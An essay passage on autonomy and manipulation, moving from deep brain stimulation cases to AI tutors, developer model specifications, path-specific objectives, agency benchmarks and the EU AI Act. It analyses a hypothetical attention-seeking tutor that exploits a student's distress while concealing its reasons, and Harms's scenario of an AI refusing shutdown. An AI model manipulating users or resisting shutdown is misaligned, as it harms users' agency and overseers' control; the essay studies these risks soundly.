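This happened to a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease, whom the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after he began deep brain stimulation, it made him manic. He behaved chaotically, believed he was a great man and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and insight returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. They could find no setting that relieved these symptoms without making him manic.

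The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose with the stimulation off, because they considered him competent only then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

With the current off, he could understand his situation and judge it by his own values but could hardly act, while with it on he could act but could no longer judge. Since disempowerment means losing any of these abilities, he was disempowered in both states, and the most his doctors could do was let him choose between them. If competence is what counts, they were right to ask him with the current off. But he was then feeling the full misery of that state, while life with the current on was only a memory or a prospect. Once manic, he might have objected to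 being on the ward, and he would presumably have been kept there under the commitment.

Checking that a patient is competent doesn't always settle which state she should make a decision in. Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient called Ruth, whose stimulator steadies her movements but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer, and she is competent whether the device is on or off. When it is on, she refuses a difficult operation that could prolong her life, but when it is off, she feels able to face the operation.

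Meier and D'Sa compare five ways of settling such a conflict. Doctors could follow the choice Ruth makes in her usual condition, her latest choice or her earliest. They could look for a treatment she would accept in both conditions. Or they could record her reasons in each condition and show them to her in the other. This last method takes the most time but gives her the most information, since she can see that only her willingness to bear the risk has changed. Yet she must always read both sets of reasons with the device either on or off, so she can't judge between them from a neutral state.

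When a direct change to someone's mind is reversible, she can compare her judgements with and without it. Ana can't do this with her philosophy lessons, because nobody can temporarily restore the way she thought in January. In this respect, a reversible direct change may leave a person more in charge than teaching does.

### An implant that only gives warnings

Even a device implanted in someone's head can influence her through her understanding. In an Australian trial, surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in fifteen people with drug-resistant epilepsy. The electrodes recorded brain activity but didn't stimulate the brain. An algorithm built with AI techniques learned each person's patterns, and a handheld unit warned them when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe.

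Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 4 mostly ignored it. Patient 3, who had coped by pretending she didn't have epilepsy, found it "always beeping and always red", felt she had no control over what she would do, and became depressed. Patient 6 first felt the device as an alien presence, but later said "it became me" and "with this device I found myself". She could bathe and bake safely, slept better and made decisions without worrying about a seizure.

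The device gave these women only a forecast, so an influence that works through a person's understanding can still do harm. We can't tell from the interviews how common either reaction is. Gilbert and colleagues also point out that Patient 6, who felt that nothing could stop her, may have overestimated what she could do.

In 2013 the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, leaving participants with implants that no company would support, and doctors advised them to have the devices removed. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that one participant, Rita Leggett, could not go to the supermarket alone before the trial. She had lived happily with her implant for three years, according to a New Yorker article excerpted in downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it. An MIT Technology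 Review report, quoted on jmason.ie (2024), says that she was the last person in the trial to give up her implant and did so very much against her will.

### Stimulators that adjust themselves

The Dutch patient's doctors set his current by hand. Newer stimulators also record brain activity near the electrodes, and an algorithm raises or lowers the current in real time, as Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*. The algorithm usually responds to a rhythm called beta activity, which is stronger when movement symptoms are worse.

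Companies began selling these adaptive systems only recently, and the evidence is still thin. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that the first large trial in people's homes enrolled 68 patients, 40 of whom continued into a follow-up lasting about ten months. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) followed eight patients through two weeks each of adaptive and constant stimulation. Their well-being improved on average with adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it, but they knew which kind they were getting. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) reports that one research group found adaptive stimulation about as good as constant stimulation for walking problems.

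The commercial systems in these studies react when the signal crosses one or two thresholds, so they are far simpler than an AI tutor. Other implants use AI to turn brain activity into the movements of a robotic arm or into computer speech for people who can't talk. A speech implant has to infer which words its user intends, and if it produces a fluent sentence she didn't mean, she needs a quick way to take it back.

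Richter (2026) argues in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that people can safely delegate some decisions to such devices. He separates operational autonomy (carrying out an action), strategic autonomy (planning one) and moral autonomy (taking responsibility for it), and thinks a device can take over parts of the first two without threatening a patient's moral autonomy. That seems right for a robotic arm that works out how to grip a cup. It is less convincing for stimulation, because Ruth's setting was meant for her muscles but changed which risks she would take.

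### Less herself or more?

Patient 6 said that the device had changed who she was and that she had found herself through it. Philosophers of authenticity tend to separate these ideas. On one view, each person has a true self to discover, and an intervention makes her more authentic if it removes something hiding that self. On the other, people create themselves through what they choose and commit to, so there is no preexisting true self for a device to reveal or distort.

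The idea of a true self is hard to apply because people disagree about what belongs to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* notes that some psychiatric patients regard their symptoms as foreign to them, while others regard them as part of who they are. The paper discusses experimental stimulation for anorexia, where doctors may be trying to change a patient's values. Her doctors will be inclined to believe her if she recovers and says that her old values came from the illness, but to call it a symptom if she says that they have taken away something she cared about. If they interpret her answers this way, they could never find out that they were wrong.

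The self-creation view avoids this, but it makes authenticity depend on what the person does with a change. Its supporters can say that Patient 6 made the implant part of herself by building a life around it, but they would have to say the same of someone who built a life around a change that others forced on her.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, take a more relaxed view. They point out that a patient whose character changes is still numerically the same person, and that only her narrative identity has changed, meaning her values, roles and idea of herself. Divorce and widowhood change that too. They think it matters most whether she finds the change disruptive or liberating. This is sensible advice for a clinic, but it relies on her approval after the change, and a patient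 in a manic state may find the change very liberating.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer interpreted the Dutch patient's choice as a dilemma between autonomy, which he had without stimulation, and authenticity, which he had with it. Richter calls this kind of reading somewhat speculative, because it rests on one patient's testimony. A plainer explanation is that he didn't want to spend his life in bed. Authenticity may be worth asking patients about, but it is too uncertain a standard for others to impose on them.

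### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

Ana's memory implant would improve an ability that was already normal. Some people's unease about this may come only from a preference for how things are now. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose checking for this by asking people who think that raising some quantity would have bad overall consequences whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than higher or lower ones, since most possible levels aren't optimal and it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

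Suppose that a month after reading something, Ana remembers 20% of it, and an implant would raise this to 25%. A critic objects that the improvement would make her bored at work. If the critic doesn't also think she would be better off at 15%, they have to explain why 20% is the best amount.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible answers. Evolution may have tuned our memories, but it did so for people who didn't need to read contracts. Adjusting to a better memory would be difficult, but Ana would only have to do it once and would keep the benefit. The implant might have unforeseen effects, but some of those could be good. A stronger objection might be that forgetting clears out stale details and lets old grievances fade. That would be a reason to expect that there is a best level of memory, but not that Ana is already at it.

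They also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

1. An illness is about to lower her memory from 20% to 15%. A treatment that permanently adds 5 points would keep it at 20%, and she should surely take it.
2. Years later the illness clears up. Because the treatment is permanent, her memory will now rise to 25%.
3. Should she damage her brain to get back to 20%? Almost nobody would say so.

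If she shouldn't, then 25% seems better for her than 20%, even after accounting for the risks and the difficulty of adjusting. That suggests she would have had reason to take the treatment even if she had never been ill.

The argument is good, within limits. A 2016 reply, *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. The argument also assumes a permanent gain, which matters particularly for an implant, because a 25% improvement in memory that a company can switch off is different from a permanent one.

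The test also works badly for values, because people judge a change in their values by the values they already have. If Ana's devotion to achievement is again rated at 0.9, she would probably dislike the thought of it falling to 0.8 or rising to 1. Under the test, she would have to explain why her current level happens to be the best, but it seems best to her because she is judging by that same devotion. Someone at 0.5 would probably think 0.5 was about right. We can test a change in memory because the standard, how well Ana's life goes, stays the same. But if the change is big enough to alter what she thinks a good life is, the standard changes too.

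### Agar's objection to radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what humans can now do. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that increasing an ability doesn't always make it more valuable to the person who has it, because much of what we value in an activity comes from doing it as humans do. We admire a great marathon runner partly because we can imagine the effort, and a being that covered the distance in a few minutes would interest us much less.

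Agar also thinks radical enhancement would change how people evaluate their own lives. He compares it to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with copies. The copies are quite content, but that gives nobody else a reason to be replaced.

On this view, Ana has little to fear from a 25% improvement, but more to fear from an implant that retained everything she read. With that implant, she could never again reread a novel and find that she had forgotten the best chapter, and the slow work of getting to know a book might stop meaning anything to her. She might not miss it afterwards, as Agar would expect.

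Bostrom and Ord's reply is that children's abilities grow enormously and their characters change with them, yet we don't think it bad for them to grow up. Agar could answer that a small child has few settled commitments to lose, whereas Ana has an adult life of them. That only partly convinces me, since an adult may be committed to something, such as understanding mathematics, that gives her a reason to want far greater powers. She then has to decide how much the possible loss Agar describes matters to her, but his objection doesn't give anyone else grounds to stop her.

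Bostrom and Ord grant that their double reversal test is less informative about very large changes. But they also imagine a series of poisonings and treatments that each pass the test and together leave a population far cleverer than it started. Ana could become radically enhanced the same way, five points at a time, much as the habit coach's weekly suggestions could take her past her own limit.

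### When greater ability changes what she values

Even if Ana chose the better memory, she may not have chosen to find her job dull. The implant can bore her without acting directly on her values, because it makes her work easy and boredom is an understandable response to easy work. She can ask herself why she is bored, and ask for harder cases. Ruth's low mood, by contrast, altered how she weighed a risk without giving her any new reason to fear it.

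Ana could use the method that Meier and D'Sa suggest for Ruth. She could write down what she thinks of her career with the implant on, spend a week with it off, write it down again and compare. Turning it off wouldn't return her to her old self, because she would remember what she was missing and might be miserable just from that. But she could still learn whether she had changed her mind about law or only outgrown her present duties.

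### Who controls the device

Ana can switch the implant off for a week only if she controls the switch. Leentjens and colleagues observe that patients can stop taking a drug or disregard a therapist's advice at any time, but depend largely on a doctor to adjust a brain stimulator. (This may be too optimistic about therapy, since an insight can be hard to put aside.) A company that supplied the software and spare parts could have even more control than the doctor.

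Such a company could raise its price, as the provider of Ana's drafting software could, but Ana would need another operation to change supplier. The Leggetts offered to remortgage their house, which gives some idea of what people would pay. The company could also benefit without threatening anyone, because Ana might hesitate to complain about it in public if she knew it could end support.

Withdrawing a device can also take away abilities or part of a person's sense of self. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) describes the removal of an implant as having robbed a person of new capacities to act, and discusses whether this raises a human rights issue. *Consent in flux* (2026) is about what happens to earlier consent when someone comes to experience a device as part of her body. A participant may agree at the start to have a device removed, but by the time she is asked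 to give it up three years later, she may regard it as part of herself.

A right to refuse removal would have helped Leggett only partly, because batteries run out, leads break and wounds get infected, and nobody would have been responsible for repairing her implant. It would do more good to make companies set aside money for maintenance before they implant anything, and to give another firm or a hospital the designs it would need to take over.

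Updates are harder to guard against, because they can change a person while the device goes on working. In 1963, a group under Robert Heath at Tulane University published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain. They labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. He pressed these himself, but the researchers decided what pressing them would do to him by varying which electrode each one controlled. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (2014) treats this as an obvious case of mind control.

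The company that owns Ana's memory implant could have a less noticeable form of this power. Suppose an update helped her recall some of what she has read a little more easily, perhaps the cases that favour one of the company's clients. If a search engine favoured those cases, she could compare its results with another's. With the implant, she would just remember those cases first, and she would probably take that as a sign that they mattered. The implant would have improved her memory, but it would also have given the company control over what she draws on when she thinks. To keep that power from the company, she would need to be able to refuse an update, go back to the previous version, and have someone the company doesn't pay test what the new one changes.

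## What can an AI be told, trained or tested to do?

Ana's tutor can change too, whenever the developer retrains the model behind it. She can't inspect the new version, but if a tutoring company built her tutor on Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, she can read the document in which the developer describes how the model should behave. Both developers' documents contain rules that count against what the attention-seeking tutor did.

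### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should help people by treating them as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and caring about their deeper interests, rather than by just pleasing them. Claude may try to change their minds with evidence, good arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. People's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to get better at programming needs a different kind of help.

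Under the rule on reliance, a tutor clearly shouldn't write Ana's essays for her, because she asked for lessons and so had already rejected that kind of reliance. The rule gives no clear answer about her career, because Ana the lawyer and Ana the teacher could both reflect carefully and approve of different lives.

The disclosure check works only if the model can report why it chose a reading. Training rewarded the attention-seeking tutor for choosing readings that brought people back, but being rewarded doesn't give the tutor access to that history when it recommends a book. If Ana asked why it had picked a bleak novel, it might answer that the novel is excellent, which could be true. A fair tutor might give the same answer.

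OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that applies directly to Ana. OpenAI wants neither a model that only seeks immediate approval nor one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

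This standard of consent requires an actual decision, not a hypothetical one. If the tutor predicts in April that Ana will leave the law, it is allowed to raise the subject but not to start planning her lessons around a career in teaching. The rule doesn't specify how much the tutor may do to bring about the decision it then respects.

OpenAI also considers a user who has asked GPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, GPT should check whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she does. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, GPT shouldn't ask, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Later instructions override earlier ones, so one sentence from Ana could cancel her two-week wait before resigning. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make earlier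 instructions a considerable nuisance to override. That would also give Ana in January more control over what she can do in June.

Under OpenAI's rules, GPT also shouldn't use what it knows about a user to slant its answers without telling her. In OpenAI's example, a user who has called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should still get the arguments on both sides. This is another standard of disclosure, and a tutor that used Ana's late-night confessions to choose her readings without telling her would break its spirit. In 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which, according to its *Model Release Notes*, discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This rule limits a kind of harm whether or not the user consents to it, so it counts against a companion that discourages Ana from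 seeing friends, even if she likes the arrangement.

The tutoring company also has obligations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", and thezvi reports that these red lines are unchanged. It is up to OpenAI to decide whether a business model that depends on students' crises crosses them.

Anthropic relies more on judgement and OpenAI more on rules. Anthropic worries that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. But Anthropic grants that rules make violations easier to spot. An outsider can check whether an AI tutor waited two weeks before helping with a resignation letter, but would find it much harder to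 check whether the tutor showed good judgement about a student's fading ambition.

Examples might help explain good judgement, but thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do when the values conflict. The angry email case is easy in this way. Nobody has published a worked answer for the case where honest lessons are making a student care less about her career without her noticing.

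OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

### How much influence does a request allow?

A developer could also try to quantify acceptable influence. Harms's penalty for changing someone's values discouraged even a conversation about the history of philosophy, and one of his readers instead proposed giving each instruction a budget equal to the influence people normally expect when they give it. "Teach me philosophy" would allow only as much influence as an ordinary philosophy course has.

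To estimate that amount, the AI would consider many straightforward ways of carrying out the instruction and how much each would change the person's values. It would then prefer a method near the middle of that range. Suppose most ordinary courses would lower Ana's devotion to achievement by 0.05 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A course that would lower it by 0.6 is suspicious. So is one that would leave it unchanged, because the tutor would have to avoid anything that might change her mind. The budget therefore counts against watered-down lessons as well as overpowering ones, unlike Harms's penalty. If the AI expected to have much more or less influence than usual, it would ask her first.

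Harms thought the idea was promising but saw that an AI could use the budget for the wrong kind of influence. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its user into holding certain values. An AI whose budget allowed for philosophy lessons could give its user propaganda instead and collect those resources without exceeding the budget.

An attention-seeking tutor can keep Ana online without as much influence as a propagandist would use. It could do so by lowering her devotion to achievement by 0.25, an ordinary amount that a good course might also produce. Harms's answer is that the AI must use its influence budget in a "central" way, as a typical teacher would, but someone then has to say which features of typical teaching matter. OpenAI can use a real budget when GPT books a business trip to London, because a limit of $4,000 means the same to everyone, but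 there is no such unit for influence.

Ana could avoid some of this by telling the AI exactly what it may change. Harms gives an example in which a person's instructions differ from his wishes. On Monday, a man wishes that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but he is wary of altering himself and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the man's instructions and leave his motivation alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An AI that served his underlying wishes might instead make him want to exercise.

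Another commenter replied that the man both wants and doesn't want the change, so an AI that understood him would notice this and ask how he would like to be helped. This is sensible and close to what OpenAI now tells GPT to do. But Harms worried about an AI confident enough not to ask. If it could read the man's desires better than he could express them, it would treat his orders as poor evidence of what he wanted. It might then refuse to shut down when he told it to, because shutting down would serve his wishes badly.

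An AI that follows people's instructions literally protects them from its misreadings of their wishes, but leaves them responsible for foreseeing the results. Suppose Ana tells her AI habit coach to lock her phone after nine. A coach that follows her words locks it, and she may spend every evening longing for it. A coach that acts on what it thinks she wants might weaken the longing, which she would probably prefer, but it might also decide that her friends' messages cause the longing and weaken her interest in her friends. The coach should offer to work on the longing and wait for her answer.

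Neither policy is enough if the AI can influence what Ana says. A tutor designed to hold her attention can do everything she asks and still benefit from getting her to ask for "one more chapter" at midnight.

### Taking away the reason to change someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses that motive. The method starts with a causal diagram of how an AI's actions lead to its reward. The designer marks as "delicate" the parts of the world that the AI shouldn't use as a means, and a person's preferences are a natural candidate. Training then gives the AI credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate parts.

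Suppose the tutor's reward is Ana's enthusiasm for her lessons, *U*. It depends on the lesson *a* and on her preferences θ. An ordinary objective scores a lesson by the preferences it will leave her with, while a path-specific one uses the preferences she would have had after some default lesson $a_0$:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a E\big[U(a,\theta_a)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \max_a E\big[U(a,\theta_{a_0})\big]$$

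The tutor can choose between two readings, and the scores are invented.

| Reading | Enthusiasm with the preferences the reading gives her | Enthusiasm with the preferences she would have had anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A bleak book that leaves her craving more | 9 | 4 |
| A clear introduction to ethics | 7 | 7 |

Under the ordinary objective, the tutor assigns the bleak book because it scores 9 and the introduction scores 7. Under the path-specific objective, it assigns the introduction. It still predicts that the bleak book would change her, but that change no longer adds to its score. The path-specific objective is close to the natural-shifts objective, under which an AI would leave Bob alone.

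The method removes an AI's motive to change something, but doesn't stop the AI from changing it as a side effect. That may be enough to protect things that an AI could easily spoil if it had a motive to, but probably wouldn't otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues have such cases in mind. Ana's values don't fit this description well, because a philosophy course can transform them without anyone trying to.

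A tutor also works by changing people, so a designer who treats every change as delicate leaves it almost nothing to do. If the course is good for Ana partly because she comes to care about honest argument, the tutor isn't rewarded for that benefit and has no incentive to choose the readings that produce it. Therapy is harder still, because her therapist aims to reduce her dread of deadlines, and an objective that ignores changes in how she feels about them can't reward success.

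A designer could mark only some changes as delicate. The tutor could earn credit when Ana explains an argument correctly or finds a flaw in it, but not for enthusiasm that comes from her new values. It would then have an incentive to improve her understanding but not to change her values. Better understanding would still change her values, so the designer would need a good model of how this happens to separate the two effects in the scores. Someone also has to decide that the tutor may aim to improve her grasp of an argument but not to change her ambition.

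### Training an assistant to leave decisions to people

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a model to empower its users. Their measure builds on the idea of empowerment as influence over what happens next. They applied it to an assistant that suggests code as people program.

One coding assistant writes only the code that a language model can easily predict. It stops where the next step is hard to predict, because that is probably where the programmer has a real choice. For example, it might write the standard lines that open a file, then leave her to decide what to do with the contents. The assistant learned from existing text, so people didn't need to rate its answers. This avoids one danger of training on ratings, which is that they may reward disempowering answers. Claude's users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average.

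In a trial, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. In separate tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192%, nearly tripling it, compared with a model with standard fine-tuning.

These results show that developers can train an assistant to stop at a useful point, but nobody tested the programmers without the assistant afterwards, so we don't know whether they became more able. Predictable code may be what a beginner most needs to practise. If a similar assistant drafted contracts with Ana, it would write the routine clauses and leave the unusual ones to her, and she might never learn the reasons for the routine ones.

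Predictability is also a poor guide to which decisions matter. If Ana always chooses the cautious wording, the assistant will learn to expect it and stop asking, even though she might have reconsidered that habit if asked. The method also doesn't measure her values, so it couldn't be used unchanged to train a tutor.

Harms suggested a more modest approach to teaching an AI not to manipulate people. Developers would choose a narrow set of tasks, try to identify every form of manipulation possible in them, and train the AI on uncontroversial examples. They would train it to be passive outside those tasks, and relax this only gradually. A reader worried that the examples would mix different ideas of manipulation, so luck would determine which one the AI learned. A tutor trained this way could become reliable at teaching logic. But Ana's questions about her career would probably fall outside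 the narrow set, and a passive answer to "should I resign?" could leave her without help when she most wanted it.

### Testing whether an assistant supports people's agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, to test AI assistants for six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. They used language models to write and check 500 simulated requests for each behaviour and to grade the assistants' replies.

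The assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency, and more capable models didn't consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. They didn't necessarily trick anyone, because an assistant may also lose marks for openly arguing with a user's stated values. Still, a single total is a bad guide for Ana because it can hide a low score on one behaviour. An assistant that scored 0.8 on five behaviours and 0.2 on avoiding value manipulation would average 0.7 and rank above one that scored 0.6 on all six. If Ana wanted a year of philosophy, she would be safer with the second assistant.

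The simulated users have no values for the assistant to change, so the benchmark measures how assistants behave, not what happens to people. It also grades single replies, and the attention-seeking tutor might never give one that a grader would object to, because the harm lies in the pattern of readings over months. Developers have also replaced many of the models it tested.

OpenAI has since published its own test of how well models follow the Model Spec, a set of evaluations presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Good results would be evidence that OpenAI can get its models to do what it tells them. They wouldn't establish that the rules protect people, because people's priorities shifted in Rahman and colleagues' experiment even though the chatbots were instructed to recommend nothing.

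To test a tutor's effects, researchers would have to follow real students. They could give some students a tutor that scores high on avoiding value manipulation and others a tutor that scores low, then compare the two groups' values and unaided reasoning after six months. If the groups did not differ, Ana could learn little from the score about how a year of lessons would affect her.

### What European law forbids

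The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some manipulation illegal. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and its first prohibition has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- the AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
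- she therefore makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The attention-seeking tutor might meet the second and third conditions, since Ana resigned while it was hiding how it chose her readings. Whether it meets the first is less certain. The company may never have meant to manipulate anyone, and lawyers could dispute whether a system that only learned what kept people talking can use a technique purposefully. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, makes clear that the company needn't have intended harm.

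Harm is the hardest condition to prove. Ana lost a large part of her income, but she says she is better off. If a court accepted her judgement, a tutor could escape the ban by changing her values until she approved. If the court ignored her judgement, it would have to decide that teaching is a worse life for her than law. The law works better when the harm doesn't depend on the victim's new values, as when a companion app talks a lonely man out of his savings.

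The same recital says the prohibitions shouldn't affect medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follow the law and medical standards, including, for example, the patient's explicit consent. Treatment for Ana's panic could qualify, even though some of it works by repetition rather than argument. Her philosophy lessons and habit coach aren't medical treatment, so this exception doesn't cover them, but they would need it only if they met the conditions of the ban. The recital also says that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself. Much influence therefore remains legal, and a tutoring company that obeys the Act may still deserve serious criticism.

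### A protocol for Ana's tutor

A careful company could do more than the law requires. The following protocol has five steps, each of which would reveal some problems and miss others.

**Agreed aims.** As with the habit coach, Ana starts by writing a page about what she wants and what would worry her, and she reviews it every two months. She might want to argue better and to understand why she wants the partnership, and she might ask the tutor not to bring up other careers unless she does. The reviews would reveal lessons that had moved into subjects she never agreed to, or a habit programme that had begun to affect her friendships. They could miss a harmful change that stayed within her aims, because even a year of crisis could fit under "understand why I want the partnership". If she rewrites the page in June, the record will show that her aims changed but not whether the tutor changed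 them fairly.

**Disclosed methods.** The company tells the student what it rewarded the AI tutor for in training. When the tutor assigns an important reading, it names two others it could have chosen, including one that argues the opposite. The student could then discover that the company rewards the tutor for the time she spends online, or notice that every assigned reading points the same way. Disclosure wouldn't reveal influence that the company doesn't know about, or bias in a tutor that lists both sides but describes one far more vividly.

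**Scheduled unaided tests.** Ana takes a test without the tutor before lessons begin and every two months afterwards. Someone outside the company gives her ten short arguments, each with a flaw to find, and then discusses her career plans with her for half an hour. If her scores with the tutor rise while her unaided scores fall, she is coming to rely on it. The discussion would show whether she can still follow a critic and answer in her own words. One bad result wouldn't prove much, because a person who finds 60% of flaws on average will find four or fewer out of ten about one time in six by luck. Two in a row would happen by luck only about one time in 36. Neither part of the test can show whether her values changed fairly.

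An outside reviewer whom the company doesn't choose or pay could examine the training rewards and, with the students' permission, a sample of their conversations. The reviewer could look for distorted beliefs, judgements and actions. They could also check whether students treat the AI as an authority, become attached to it, depend on it or are in a vulnerable state, since Anthropic treats these conditions as making disempowerment more likely.

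Comparing many students would reveal patterns that no single transcript can show. Suppose the tutor assigns an unsettling reading on 20% of ordinary evenings, but on 60% of evenings after a student has skipped a lesson. Ana's record might contain three such readings, each easy to defend. Across a thousand students, the pattern would be strong evidence that the tutor uses distress to bring people back. An honest tutor might also argue so well that its students almost always end up agreeing with it. The reviewer would probably find nothing wrong with that tutor unless someone also checked how often students of different tutors reach different conclusions.

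**An easy exit.** Ana can cancel in one step, keep her notes and get a refund for unused lessons. The tutor doesn't try to persuade her to stay. The company also schedules a month without lessons halfway through the year, so that she can find out what leaving is like without deciding to leave. If she can't plan a week or settle a disagreement at work during that month, she has become dependent. If she feels relieved, the lessons may have been keeping her in turmoil. A student who never wants to leave may be enjoying excellent lessons or may no longer be able to imagine doing without them, so the company shouldn't treat a high renewal rate as evidence that its tutor is safe.
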